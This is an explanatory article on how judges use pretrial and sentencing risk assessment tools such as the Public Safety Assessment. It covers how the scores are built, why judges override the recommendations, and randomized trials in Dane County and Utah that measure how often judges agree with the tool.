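# Judges and Risk Scores: When They Follow, When They Override, and What Changes Their Choices

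## How a risk score reaches a judge and what counts as an override

A pretrial risk assessment tool estimates how likely an arrested person is to miss a court date or be arrested again before the case ends. This estimate, expressed as a number or level, is the risk score. Courts in much of the United States give the score to the judges who decide on bail, and similar tools inform sentencing and parole. The score often comes with a recommendation, such as "release without cash bail", based on a rule that officials chose. The judge is free to decide differently, and a decision that differs from the recommendation is an override.

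A risk assessment tool changes nothing if judges ignore it, and judges who always follow it will repeat its errors. Anyone introducing one therefore needs to know how often judges depart from it, why, and with what results. Answering those questions requires knowing what information the judge receives, how long the judge has to decide, and which choices the law allows.

### From arrest to the bail decision

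Daniel Cole is a fictional 27-year-old whom police in Madison, Wisconsin, arrest on a Monday evening for stealing a car. He has one misdemeanor conviction, for which he paid a fine. A second misdemeanor case is still open, and he missed a court date last spring. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020) describes the real procedure his case would follow, as observed during a trial in Dane County, which includes Madison.

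Because the car theft is a felony charge, Cole cannot leave jail by posting a preset sum, as people with misdemeanor charges can. He must appear before a court commissioner, the judicial officer who handles first appearances in the county. A local rule sets that hearing within 48 hours of arrest, which means Wednesday afternoon.

On Wednesday morning the jail sends its list of arrestees to the assessors, two employees in the court clerk's office. They search state court records, the FBI's crime database and public databases from other places, and type what they find into a program that computes the scores. They do not interview Cole, because the tool's makers wanted to avoid the expense and legal trouble. The assessors complete 15 to 30 assessments on an average day. They print at least four copies of each report, and the prosecutor and the public defender usually get theirs only minutes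 before the session begins.

The commissioner also has a police officer's sworn statement describing the arrest, and the prosecutor provides the charges and some criminal history. An assistant from the public defender's office tried to see Cole in jail that morning to ask how long he has lived in the county, whether he has family there and whether he has a job. Anything the judge knows or senses that the tool does not use is private information, and people usually cite it as the reason to leave the decision with a person.

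The hearing then takes three to seven minutes, and a session covers roughly 20 to 40 people in 90 to 150 minutes. The commissioner rereads the charges, the officer's statement and the printout, then hears both lawyers. If a lawyer wants something different from the printout, the commissioner often asks why. If nobody has mentioned the printout as the case is about to end, an assessor in the courtroom frequently brings it up.

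Decisions are often quick in other places too, though the details differ. *Some Observations* (Stemen and Griffin) found that bond hearings in four Illinois counties took four to six minutes before the state abolished cash bail in 2023. Hearings in which prosecutors seek detention have since become longer, with medians of 10 to 30 minutes depending on the county. In the four Utah counties studied in *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026), the judge makes the first decision without a hearing. The judge logs in to an online system, reads the file and enters a decision, with no argument from the defendant or either lawyer.

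The commissioner has two main choices for Cole. With a signature bond, Wisconsin's working version of release on recognizance, Cole promises to return and pays nothing up front. With cash bail, he stays in jail until he deposits the amount the commissioner sets. Either can carry conditions such as monitoring or drug testing. Wisconsin law also allows detention without bail, but the procedure is so burdensome that Greiner and colleagues found no record of anyone trying it. Setting bail higher than Cole can pay has much the same effect. Utah's judges choose among release on recognizance, low cash bail, high cash bail and remand (jail with no chance to post bail).

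### Nine facts, two scales and a flag

The printout comes from the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). The philanthropy Arnold Ventures developed it from about 750,000 past cases, and Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah adopted it statewide, according to *About the Public Safety Assessment*, a page from Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research (APPR), which trains courts to use the PSA. The PSA turns nine facts about a defendant into points for three outcomes. The first is failure to appear, which means missing a hearing so that the court issues a warrant or something similar. The second is a new arrest for any offence while the case is pending, and the third is a new arrest for a violent offence. Cole's assessment is below, using the point values in APPR's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020). A dash means that a fact does not count towards that outcome.

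| Fact | Cole | Failure to appear | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age at arrest | 27 | – | 0 | 0 (counts only with a violent charge) |
| Current offence violent | No | – | – | 0 |
| Charge already pending | Yes | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Prior misdemeanor conviction | Yes | 1 (any conviction) | 1 | 1 (any conviction) |
| Prior felony conviction | No | no further points | 0 | no further points |
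| Prior violent conviction | No | – | 0 | 0 |
| Missed court in past two years | Once | 2 | 1 | – |
| Missed court longer ago | No | 0 | – | – |
| Prior sentence to incarceration | No | – | 0 | – |
| **Points** | | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| **Result** | | 4 on a scale of 1 to 6 | 4 on a scale of 1 to 6 | No flag (needs 4 points) |

Small facts can change the scores. A second missed court date within two years would raise Cole's failure-to-appear score to 5 and leave his new-arrest score at 4. If his old misdemeanor had brought a jail sentence instead of a fine, his new-arrest score would be 5. The scores leave out race and gender, along with much that a judge might care about, including his job, his home and any drug habit. The car theft counts only as "not violent".

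A clerk could do this arithmetic on paper, although Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research (2022) prohibits hand scoring because people make mistakes. The PSA's weights are fixed, and the tool does not learn from new cases. The weights appear to come from logistic regression, a standard method for estimating how much each fact raises the odds of an outcome, with the results rounded to whole numbers. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on such tools, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) conclude that most tools now in use are statistical checklists of this older kind and involve no machine learning. The only exception they could identify in use was at Pennsylvania's parole board.

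COMPAS, the most prominent commercial tool, belongs to Equivant. The company publishes little about how the tool works, but outside reconstructions suggest that it, too, is a simple weighted sum. COMPAS became famous in 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica reported racial disparities in its errors and other researchers, using a different statistical test, found no evidence of bias (DeMichele, Comfort and colleagues, *The Intuitive-Override Model*).

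The common measure of how well these tools predict is the AUC (area under the curve). It is the chance that a tool gave a higher score to a randomly chosen released defendant who missed court than to a randomly chosen one who did not, counting a tie as half. Coin flips would score 0.5 and a perfect tool would score 1. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a systematic review by Desmarais and colleagues that found AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73 for six pretrial tools, including the PSA and COMPAS. At those values, a tool puts such a pair in the wrong order about 27 to 36 times in a hundred, if ties are settled by coin flip. That is clearly better than chance, but far from enough to predict with certainty what Cole will do.

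Researchers prefer the AUC to the percentage of correct predictions because even a useless tool can have a high percentage when the outcome is rare. If fewer than 5% of defendants reoffend, a tool that predicts nobody will reoffend is correct more than 95% of the time. The AUC still has two limits. Researchers can observe outcomes only for people whom judges released, which is called the selective outcomes problem. The AUC also measures how well a tool ranks people by risk, so it doesn't show how often people with a given score reoffend.

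That rate has to come from local data. Boone County Adult Court Services' *Boone County, Missouri Release Conditions Matrix (RCM)* gives a 71% likelihood of appearing in court for people with Cole's failure-to-appear score and a 78% likelihood of staying arrest-free for people with his new-arrest score. Even at the top score of 6, the figures are 60% and 70%. A new-arrest score of 3 goes with an 87% likelihood of staying arrest-free in Boone County but 75% on a sample report from *Montana Pretrial Public Safety Assessment* (Montana Court Administrator's Office, 2026). In Dane County, actual rates of missed court rose only modestly as the score went up, according to the final results of the trial there, reported in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024).

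### Prediction, recommendation and decision

Cole's two 4s and the missing flag are a prediction and include no advice about release. To turn the prediction into a recommendation, local officials write a table with one scale across the top, the other down the side, and a release level in each box. Courts have called it a decision-making framework or, more recently, a release conditions matrix. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* advises judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers, police and jail staff to draw it up together, based on state law and how many people the county can afford to supervise.

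The results vary a good deal. The entries below come from Boone County's table, the one in the City of New Orleans' *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model*, and Arizona's 2015 table in the Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *PSA Decision Making Framework* (2015). They assume no violence flag and a charge that triggers no special rule.

| Table | Scores of 4 and 4 (Cole) | Scores of 5 and 5 |
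|---|---|---|
| Boone County | Release, with check-ins at least twice a month | Release, with weekly check-ins |
| New Orleans | Release, with intensive supervision | Detention hearing |
| Arizona, 2015 | Release, with the strictest of three levels of conditions | Maximum conditions, if the judge releases at all |

The same two scores of 5 lead to a recommendation of weekly check-ins in Missouri and a detention hearing in Louisiana. The difference reflects how much risk each place will tolerate and what it can pay for. Arizona's rule also moved defendants up a level for listed charges such as domestic violence, whatever their scores. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Responsible Use of the PSA* now advises against such automatic increases and recommends leaving those cases to the judge.

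The judge makes the decision, but people in court tend to talk about it as if it were the same thing as the score and the recommendation. In a Dane County hearing that the Associated Press (2019) reported, the defendant had three open misdemeanor cases, one of them from a fight with his fiancée, and had missed a court date. Commissioner Brian Asmus called it "a close call", then ordered a signature bond and said that he would "go along with the Public Safety Assessment". Strictly speaking, he followed the county's table, which turns the PSA's scores into a recommendation.

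Jason Hanson, another Dane County commissioner, held most of the hearings during the trial. He told Greiner and colleagues that he began with the failure-to-appear score and the missed court dates behind it, then checked for a pending case, then read the new-arrest score. He called the system "the best tool I have", but he paid less attention to the recommendation than to the scores because he suspected that it came out of a debate about community standards and had little evidence to support it.

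This distinction matters when studying overrides because judges can make the same override for different reasons. One judge may think Cole is more likely to return to court than his score implies. Another may accept the score but think the recommended supervision is excessive for that level of risk. Both order something milder, and the court file records the same override. Better data might persuade the first judge but would not persuade the second, whose objection to the table is about policy.

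### Harsh and lenient overrides

Suppose the recommendation for Cole under Dane County's table is a signature bond. The commissioner reads in the officer's statement that Cole gave a false name when the police stopped him, and sets cash bail of $1,000. This is a harsh override, a decision stricter than the recommendation. The next defendant has missed court several times, and the recommendation on her printout is cash bail. Her lawyer explains that she was in hospital on two of those dates, and the commissioner releases her on a signature bond, which is a lenient override.

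Whether lenient or harsh overrides are more common depends on the place. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) counted 162 lenient overrides and 70 harsh ones among 948 Dane County cases in which the commissioner had the printout. Harsh overrides were more common in the Utah data of Imai, Shin and colleagues. Among cases in which judges had the PSA, 46.1% ended in cash bail despite a recommendation of release on recognizance, and 5.6% ended in release against the recommendation.

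These figures compare judges' decisions with a table's recommendations, so they don't measure how tough the judges are. A severe table will produce lenient overrides even when the judges are ordinary. Dane County's table was severe at the top end. It recommended cash bail above $2,500 in 28.75% of cases, while commissioners ordered bail that high in 6.12% (Dane County Community Justice Council, 2021).

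The number of overrides also depends on how finely the analyst sorts decisions. Ben-Michael and colleagues distinguish only signature bonds from cash bail, and leave aside conditions such as monitoring. Dane County's table has four levels: signature bond, up to $500, $501 to $2,500, and more than $2,500. If the recommendation is for more than $2,500 and the commissioner sets bail at $200, a defendant who has only $200 can go home instead of staying in jail. That decision counts as a lenient override if the analyst uses all four levels, but as agreement if the analyst uses only two categories.

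Detention raises a similar problem. As DeMichele and colleagues explain, the older PSA tables could include a recommendation to detain, and the newer ones do not. Under the current guidance, the table applies only after the judge has decided to release someone. A judge who detains a defendant with low scores therefore does not contradict the table, though most people would call the decision a harsh override. An evaluation has to state whether it counts such cases as overrides, because its override rate will mean little otherwise.

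### Bail and sentencing

At the bail stage Cole has not been found guilty, so the judge's task is narrow. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) describes a consensus that courts should avoid jailing people before trial unless the risks of release are high enough. States differ on which risks count. Arizona and Iowa direct judges to consider, among other factors, whether the defendant might miss court or commit a new crime, while the New York provision cited in the paper concerns only the return to court.

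Under Wisconsin law, a commissioner may consider the gravity of the charge and the defendant's record when setting bail, but the amount may be no more than is necessary to assure that the defendant appears. Other conditions can serve to protect people from serious bodily harm or to prevent the intimidation of witnesses. A fear that Cole will steal another car is therefore not a lawful reason to raise the amount. A commissioner might reject a recommendation of high cash bail because a high new-arrest score drove it, even while believing that the score is accurate. So even at bail, an override is imperfect evidence that the commissioner disagrees with the prediction, though any such disagreement is at least supposed to be about misconduct before trial.

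Sentencing has no such limit. The person has been convicted, and the sentence also serves desert, the idea that punishment should fit the wrong, and deterrence, the hope that it will discourage others. For example, a recommendation based on risk alone would keep a 58-year-old accountant with no record and a low risk score out of prison, even if she had emptied a pension fund. A judge who imprisons her may agree that she will never do it again but think that the theft deserves prison. A judge who gives a persistent shoplifter a short sentence may expect him back in court within the year but think that the offence is too small to justify more.

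Later arrest records could not show that either decision was mistaken, because neither depended on a different forecast. An override rate from a sentencing court therefore cannot be compared with one from a bail court as if both measured how much judges distrust the score.

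## Why judges depart from the score: intuition, missing facts and blame

A commissioner who sets cash bail for Daniel Cole when the tool recommends a signature bond may have taken a dislike to him. She may know something about him that the tool does not count, or she may be worried about bad press if he steals another car. In some courts, the judge may not have looked at the recommendation. A county that wants fewer bad overrides has to find out which of these reasons applies, because longer hearings will do little about a judge's fear of bad press, and better data won't help if she never reads the printout.

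### The intuitive-override model

Legal scholars have long disagreed about how judges decide. Formalists hold that judges apply rules to facts step by step, while realists hold that judges follow a hunch and find the reasons afterwards. *Blinking on the Bench* (Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2007) draws on both views in its intuitive-override model, in which a judge usually starts with a hunch and sometimes corrects it after further thought.

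Guthrie and colleagues base their model on psychologists' distinction between two kinds of thinking. Intuition, or System 1, is fast, automatic and effortless, while deliberation, or System 2, is slow and takes concentration. They believe that judges mostly decide by intuition and should use deliberation to check it, especially when it is likely to mislead them. They don't want judges to give up intuition, which can be very good. A chess grandmaster, for example, sees the right move at a glance because she has learned from years of games which moves win.

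At a conference in June 2006, Florida trial judges took the cognitive reflection test, three short questions by the decision researcher Shane Frederick. Each question has a wrong answer that comes to mind at once, and finding the right one takes a moment's thought. One asks for the price of a ball if a bat and a ball together cost $1.10 and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents. The intuitive answer, ten cents, is wrong because the bat would then cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

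| Question | Right answer | Tempting answer | Judges who were right | Judges who gave the tempting answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price of the ball | 5 cents | 10 cents | 28.2% | 69.4% |
| Time for 100 machines to make 100 widgets, if 5 machines make 5 in 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 100 minutes | 44.0% | 32.1% |
| Time for lily pads to cover half a lake, if the patch doubles daily and fills the lake in 48 days | 47 days | 24 days | 50.4% | 33.7% |

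The 252 judges who answered all three questions got 1.23 right on average, almost the same as the 1.24 Frederick found among 3,428 people, mostly students. Only 37 judges got all three right, and 77 got none. The judges who wrongly answered ten cents tended to think the question was easy. On average they expected 91% of their colleagues to get it right, while the judges who answered correctly expected 65%. Scores were practically unrelated to years on the bench.

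Experiments with legal problems are better evidence of how judges decide cases than a puzzle at a conference. In one, 75 judges decided how much to award a schoolteacher who had lost his right arm after a delivery truck sideswiped him. Some heard only that he wanted a significant payment, while others heard that his lawyer had demanded $10 million in failed settlement talks. The median award was $700,000 without the figure and $1 million with it. The means differed more, at $808,000 and $2.21 million.

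This is anchoring, in which a number seen early pulls later judgments toward it. A lawyer's demand might carry a little information about how bad the injury was, but a second experiment used a number that carried none, the $75,000 minimum for bringing such a case in federal court. Judges who first ruled on whether the claim reached that minimum awarded an average of $882,000, compared with $1,249,000 among judges who had not seen the figure.

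Another experiment tested how federal magistrate judges handle percentages. The judges read about a barrel that fell on a passer-by as workers hoisted it into a warehouse, and they estimated the chance that carelessness caused the accident. The workers secure one barrel in 1,000 carelessly. A carelessly secured barrel breaks loose 90% of the time, and a safely secured one 1% of the time. Out of 100,000 barrels, 90 of the 100 carelessly secured ones fall, as do 999 of the other 99,900. Carelessness therefore accounts for 90 of 1,089 falls, or 8.3%. About 40% of the judges picked the correct range, 0–25%, and about as many picked the highest, 76–100%.

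The judges who picked the highest range had probably confused the chance of a fall given carelessness with the chance of carelessness given a fall. Judges can easily make the same mistake with a risk score. A judge who notices that people who skip court tend to have high scores may conclude that people with high scores tend to skip court, although most people appear in court even in Boone County's top group.

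In one problem, about a police search of a car, knowing what the search had found made little difference to judges' rulings. Of those who did not know what was in the trunk, 23.9% found good enough grounds for a warrant, compared with 27.7% of those who knew that the officer had found drugs and a murder weapon. That difference is small enough to be chance. Guthrie and colleagues suggest that the dense case law on searches prompted the judges to think carefully. Judges probably have much less to prompt careful thought in a bail hearing, which lasts a few minutes and depends on a broad judgment about risk.

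Bail decisions also give judges little chance to learn from experience. Guthrie and colleagues note that a judge who releases someone may never find out whether that person came back to court, and they recommend that courts at least send judges this information. Even then, a judge could discover a mistaken release but never a mistaken detention, because of the selective outcomes problem.

None of these experiments involved a bail decision or a risk score. They make it plausible that hunches drive many overrides, but they can't show how many.

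### Two different things called an override

In the intuitive-override model, a judge "overrides" a hunch by correcting it through deliberation. Research on risk tools uses "override" to mean departing from the tool's recommendation, so calling the mental step a "correction" avoids confusion.

Overriding the tool and correcting a hunch can each happen without the other. Suppose again that the tool recommends a signature bond for Cole. If the commissioner dislikes the look of him and sets cash bail at once, she has overridden the tool without correcting her hunch. If she feels the same dislike but reads the assessment, thinks again and orders the signature bond, she has corrected her hunch and followed the tool. If she is at first inclined to release him, but works through the officer's statement, decides that the false name he gave matters and sets cash bail, she has done both. If nothing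 about Cole bothers her and she glances at the printout and orders what it recommends, she has done neither.

How often judges override the score therefore does not show whether they are thinking carefully or acting on impulse.

### What judges who use the PSA say

DeMichele and colleagues used the intuitive-override model to interpret interviews with judges about the PSA, but they state that they did not test the model. The judges worked in three cities that had adopted the PSA early: one on the East Coast with about a million people, one in the Midwest with about 500,000 and one on the West Coast with about 250,000. Interviews lasted 45 to 90 minutes. The researchers do not report how many judges they interviewed, and the three courts had no consistent records of how often judges followed the recommendations.

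All the judges found some value in the PSA and tended to describe it as "one tool among many". But they also wanted the defendant's story, such as whether someone who kept missing court had an addiction or a mental illness, because that would affect whether to send the person to a treatment or diversion programme or release them under supervision.

The judges' examples of overrides mostly came from cases where they thought the circumstances mattered. In domestic violence cases, they wanted the police reports, the victim's own account and a lethality assessment, which estimates the danger that an abuser will kill. If the victim was afraid, they would consider departing from the recommendation. One judge said he would override if there was a weapons charge or if he knew the defendant had mental health problems. Another was inclined to override in public nuisance cases. People facing these charges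 return to court repeatedly and miss many dates, so they score very high and the tool recommends against release, which she thought was counterproductive.

One judge said it was hard to accept releasing someone accused of a felony burglary when the research indicated that the person would not come back with another one. The intuitive-override model concerns this kind of conflict between hunch and data. However, the interview does not establish what the judge did next, and people interviewed about their reasons will generally supply some. A judge who acted on a hunch could cite the victim's statement, as could a judge who acted on that statement.

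An experiment could better test whether overrides come from intuition. If they do, they should become less common when judges have more time with the same file or must write down the arguments on both sides before ruling. The file has to stay the same because extra time in a real hearing also brings out extra facts, which could lead to more overrides.

### Facts the tool does not have

The classic argument for letting people depart from a formula comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl's book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, and then someone learns that he has just broken his leg. Any sensible person would drop the forecast, because the formula doesn't account for broken legs and the injury will almost certainly keep him from going.

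Meehl did not mean that people should feel free to depart from formulas in general. A broken leg is easy to verify, almost decisive, and too rare to be worth building into the formula. Most facts that tempt people to make an exception are nothing like that. In a 1996 review that DeMichele and colleagues cite, Meehl and William Grove concluded that even crude statistical methods predicted more accurately than expert judgment.

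The defendant who missed court because she was in hospital is close to a broken-leg case. The PSA counts her missed dates but not the reason for them, which her lawyer can document with hospital records. Cole's false name is a weaker case. The PSA also leaves out this fact, but many people who lie to the police still come to court. A victim's fear bears on the danger to one person, while the PSA's violence flag concerns an arrest for violence against anyone.

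Judges also make exceptions when no fact is missing. Esthappan (2024), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, interviewed 27 judges in four large urban courts. One of them, called Judge Garcia in the article, described a 62-year-old with 0.1 gram of crack, a high score and a recommendation of maximum conditions or electronic monitoring. She rejected the recommendation because the score came from a long criminal history. The tools in all four courts already counted age and criminal record, so she was weighing the same facts differently.

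Some months later, Esthappan watched her detain a man with a low score who was facing a battery charge involving a gun with an extended ammunition magazine. The tool did not count weapons, so this decision is more likely to reflect a missing fact, although she may have been thinking about how much harm he could do rather than how likely he was to do it.

To test whether judges override a score because of a fact it omits or because of intuition, a researcher could give them written cases with the same score and remove that fact from half of the cases. If judges override just as often without the fact, it was not the reason. The researcher could also have several judges read each file separately. Nearly all of them should recognise a true broken leg, whereas hunches are more likely to vary between judges (unless they share a prejudice). Neither method would show that the additional facts improve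 decisions, which requires evidence about what defendants went on to do.

### Fear of blame

Some judges had reasons that had little to do with the defendant. Esthappan's interviews, from July 2022 to July 2023, included 44% of the judges who handled pretrial hearings in the four courts. The judges described pressure from heavy caseloads with little information, from a legal duty to protect the public while imposing the least restrictive conditions, and from the public. In two of the courts, judges had to stand for re-election. Judges in one of those two talked about a newspaper rule, meaning that they didn't want to read about today's decision in tomorrow's paper.

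Judges risk blame mostly for releasing people. A release may make the news if the person then hurts somebody, while jailing someone who would have caused no trouble will not. A judge who fears blame therefore has a reason to override a low score with a harsher decision, but very little reason to override a high score with a more lenient one.

Esthappan argues that judges use scores strategically, citing them when they help to justify a decision and setting them aside when they do not. Judges often opened hearings by announcing that a statistically validated assessment guided their decisions. When they departed from it, they would say they were doing so "despite" the score and give their own view of the case. Esthappan emphasises that this helps judges to defend punitive decisions, but scores can also help them to defend lenient ones. A judge whom the article calls Judge Hall said that when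 a victim wanted someone locked up, he would sometimes point to the score to justify release.

A recommendation seems to protect judges from blame when they follow it, whether it favours release or detention. But a judge who releases someone against a recommendation faces more blame if the release goes wrong than she would have faced with no recommendation at all. Economists have modelled this idea formally.

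Researchers can detect the influence of blame by looking for events that change the publicity around a decision without changing anything about the defendant. Esthappan cites Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), who found that judges were more likely to make harsh overrides after police arrested a different released defendant in the area for a violent crime, even though that arrest gave judges no information about the defendants who came to court afterward.

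Fear of blame seems to explain this pattern, but intuition could too. After a shocking crime, violence comes to mind more easily, and a judge may honestly overestimate the risk. Comparing judges who are about to face the voters with judges who are about to retire, and so have less to lose from blame, can help separate the two explanations. If both groups become equally harsh, memory of the crime is the better explanation, but if only the judges facing an election change, it is probably blame.

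Esthappan's study cannot settle this, because it relies on judges' own accounts and does not measure their effect on release decisions. It does suggest that elections are only part of the pressure, since worries about the political standing of risk scores seemed greater in the other two courts, where bail reform had become publicly disputed.

### When judges do not look at the recommendation

These explanations assume that the judge has seen the recommendation, which is often not true in Pennsylvania. Since July 2020, the Pennsylvania Code's *Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument standards* have provided that courts "shall use" a state risk tool at sentencing. In *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 15 criminal court judges in five counties and found only two who regularly consulted the tool. Neither could remember a case in which it had affected what they did.

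The tool produces a score from 0 to 18 and sorts people into low, typical and high risk, but the judge sees neither the number nor the category. If the risk is low or high, the words "Additional Information" appear on a form the judge receives anyway. They mean the judge should consider ordering a presentence report, a background investigation of the defendant. If the risk is typical, the form shows "NA". The hope was that more reports in the right cases would help judges find people who could have an alternative to the usual sentence.

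Earlier versions of the tool included a risk score. *Legitimacy and Risk Assessment at Sentencing* (2025) describes a decade of development with several public hearings and reports. According to Pruss, the state's sentencing commission received more than 100 mostly hostile submissions between 2017 and 2019, many of them about racial bias. The commission responded by removing the most disputed features, including the score.

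What remained was of little use to the judges. Some routinely ordered a presentence report for every trial case, while others almost never did. Nearly half thought the reports did not help, often because they could learn the same things by talking to the defendant. A report can also take 60 days or more, which could keep someone with a minor charge in jail for two extra months. Many judges barely knew the tool existed. Several asked Pruss to show them where on the form to look, and one phoned a supervising judge during the interview because they did not believe their county had such a tool.

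Pruss considers two other explanations, distrust of algorithms and fear of losing discretion to them, and she heard some of both from judges. One judge insisted that they had been elected as "a judge, not a robot". But distrust usually came up only after she probed for concerns, and a small majority of the judges supported risk tools at some stage of the criminal process. A general dislike of algorithms also can't explain why one self-described cheerleader for risk tools ignored the state's tool, which the judge did because the county already had a more detailed one that the judge liked better.

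Only 17% of the judges Pruss approached agreed to take part, and she discloses that she has campaigned against this kind of technology. Her conclusion that courts should abandon risk tools therefore calls for some caution. Her finding that judges ignored this tool is much more reliable, because the commission's own data showed no change in how often judges ordered reports.

Such cases can mislead anyone who counts overrides. A judge who orders a report for every defendant will agree with every "Additional Information" notice, even without reading any. The simplest check is to ask judges, just after they rule, what the recommendation was. A judge who followed a hunch over the tool should be able to answer, unlike one who never looked. Another check is to move the notice to the top of the form, or to train the judges in one group of counties first. If use rises while the judges' opinions of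 risk tools stay the same, the obstacle was organisational.

A more accurate score would not remove that obstacle. The Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing's *Reports and Publications* page lists a revalidation of the tool, a new check on how well it predicts, but few of the complaints Pruss heard were about accuracy. The problem also extends beyond one badly designed form. *Judging Risk* (Garrett and Monahan, 2020) found inconsistent use even in Virginia, whose sentencing tool others had held up as a national model. Citing that work, Pruss reports that Virginia's judges differed widely in how much they knew about risk assessment and whether they followed it.

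### Can a score interrupt a hunch?

DeMichele and colleagues conclude from the intuitive-override model that if judges rely too much on intuition, a risk score might act as a "cognitive speed bump" that makes them stop and think. This can work only if the score conflicts with the judge's hunch and the judge notices the conflict and reconsiders.

In interviews, the judges who liked the PSA best tended to see it as confirming a decision they had already reached. They thought it would be most useful to younger and less experienced colleagues, and Pruss often heard the same in Pennsylvania. The Florida results give some reason to doubt that experienced judges would benefit less, since judges with long experience did no better than newcomers on the cognitive reflection test.

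A judge whom Esthappan calls Judge Brown described two ways of using a score. When he sees a high score and has time, he looks for what produced it and asks himself whether he agrees, which is close to what DeMichele and colleagues hope for. But when he has run into court without preparing, he said, he opens the file and goes straight to the number. The score then replaces deliberation in the rushed hearings where, if the model is right, a check is most needed.

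A judge who begins with the score, as Commissioner Hanson did in Dane County, may anchor on it, so that the score shapes the first impression it was supposed to test. The judge's decision will then match the score, and it will look as if the judge had weighed the evidence and been persuaded.

If the score predicts better than the judge's hunch would have, drifting towards it will improve her predictions without any additional thought. But she will also be less likely to notice an unusual fact that the score leaves out (the "broken leg"). A court therefore has to decide whether it wants the score to inform judges' first impressions or to serve as a check on them, since the same printout may not do both well.

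Courtroom remarks do not show how a score affected a judge's decision. When Commissioner Asmus went along with the PSA, the assessment may have changed his mind, helped him decide a question on which he had no firm view, or given him a respectable reason for what he was going to do anyway.

An experiment with written cases could distinguish between these possibilities. Each judge would make a provisional decision, see a score that the researchers had varied at random, and then make a final decision. If the score makes judges question their hunches, those who disagree with it should go back to the file and change their minds mainly when the file supports the score. If it only confirms hunches, judges who disagree with it will keep their decisions, while those who agree with it will become more confident. If it works as an anchor, decisions will move towards the score whether or not the file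 supports it. One weakness of this design is that writing down a first decision may itself make judges think harder, or make them more reluctant to change it.

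## Measuring whether judges follow a tool

The simplest statistic about the use of a risk tool is the agreement rate, the share of cases in which the judge's decision matches the tool's recommendation. A court can calculate it from its own records, but it doesn't measure how much judges rely on the tool, because they often reach the same answer without its help. If the tool recommends a signature bond for Daniel Cole and the commissioner orders one, she may have followed the recommendation, or she may have seen a 27-year-old with one minor conviction and ordered the bond she would have ordered anyway.

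An evaluator also needs to know how often judges match recommendations they haven't seen. Comparing that rate with the rate among judges who saw the recommendations measures the effect of showing judges the tool. Ordinary court records don't allow this comparison, because once a court adopts a tool, its judges usually get the printout in every case.

### Matching recommendations that judges never saw

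Imai and colleagues made this comparison in their Utah trial. The researchers know what the PSA recommended for every defendant, but judges could see the recommendation only for a randomly chosen group. Defendants stayed in the same group if they were arrested again, but the published analysis uses only each person's first arrest, which gives 9,855 cases from Davis, Morgan, Utah and Weber counties. In both groups, judges had the charges, the arresting officer's sworn statement and any criminal history they chose to look up online. The study excludes people with records from other states that Utah's software could not read, so its results may not hold for them.

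The table below sorts the cases by the PSA's recommendation and the judge's decision. The first four rows of each column add up to 100%.

| Recommendation and decision | Judge did not see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Release on recognizance recommended and granted | 13.3% | 18.0% |
| Release on recognizance recommended, cash bail set | 52.7% | 46.1% |
| Something stricter recommended, release on recognizance granted | 5.0% | 5.6% |
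| Something stricter recommended, cash bail set | 29.0% | 30.3% |
| **Agreement rate** | **42.3%** | **48.3%** |

Utah's judges matched the PSA's recommendation in 48% of cases when they saw it (right-hand column), but they would have matched it in 42% without seeing it (left-hand column). The 48% therefore doesn't measure how often the PSA changed their decisions. If seeing a recommendation never pushes a judge away from it, the PSA changed about six decisions in every hundred. If it sometimes does, more than six moved toward the recommendation and some others moved away from it, and the trial can measure only the difference between those two numbers.

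Nearly all the change came in cases where the PSA recommended release on recognizance, where it made judges somewhat more lenient. They granted release on recognizance in 20% of those cases without the PSA (13.3 out of 66.0) and in 28% with it (18.0 out of 64.1). When the PSA recommended something stricter, judges set cash bail about 85% of the time without it and 84% with it, a difference small enough to be chance. The PSA may have had no visible effect in those cases because judges were already setting bail in most of them.

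Comparing agreement separately for each kind of recommendation also corrects a small distortion in the overall rate. By chance, the group whose judges saw the PSA had slightly more of the stricter recommendations, which Utah's judges tend to match anyway. With the same mix in both groups, agreement would have risen by about five points instead of six.

The trial in Dane County had a similar design. The clerk's staff computed the PSA for everyone but handed out the printout only if the case number ended in an even digit. If Cole's number had ended in 7, the staff would still have computed his scores, but neither the commissioner nor the lawyers would have seen them. Ben-Michael and colleagues report first-year figures, sorting decisions into signature bonds and cash bail.

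| | Agreement without the PSA | Agreement with the PSA | Rise | Agreement by chance, without the PSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utah | 42.3% | 48.3% | 6.0 points | 39.9% |
| Dane County, first year | 69.9% | 75.5% | 5.6 points | 56.7% |

Showing the PSA to Dane County's commissioners had about the same effect as showing it to Utah's judges, although the commissioners seem to take it far more seriously if judged by agreement rates alone. The Dane County estimate is less precise because it comes from a fifth as many cases. Its standard error is 2.0 points, so the true rise could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.7 to 9.5 points.

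The last column of the table helps explain the gap between the two places. It gives the agreement rate that would result if the recommendations were shuffled randomly among defendants. Without the printout, Dane County's commissioners ordered signature bonds in 74.8% of cases, and the recommendation was a signature bond in 63.5%. Shuffled recommendations would match on a signature bond in 0.748 × 0.635, or 47.5%, of cases and on cash bail in 0.252 × 0.365, or 9.2%, for a total of 56.7%. Much of Dane County's high agreement rate therefore arises because signature bonds were both the most common decision and the most common recommendation. In Utah, most recommendations were for release but judges mostly set bail, so shuffled recommendations would match only 40% of the time. Judges who had not seen the PSA agreed with its recommendations only slightly more often than that.

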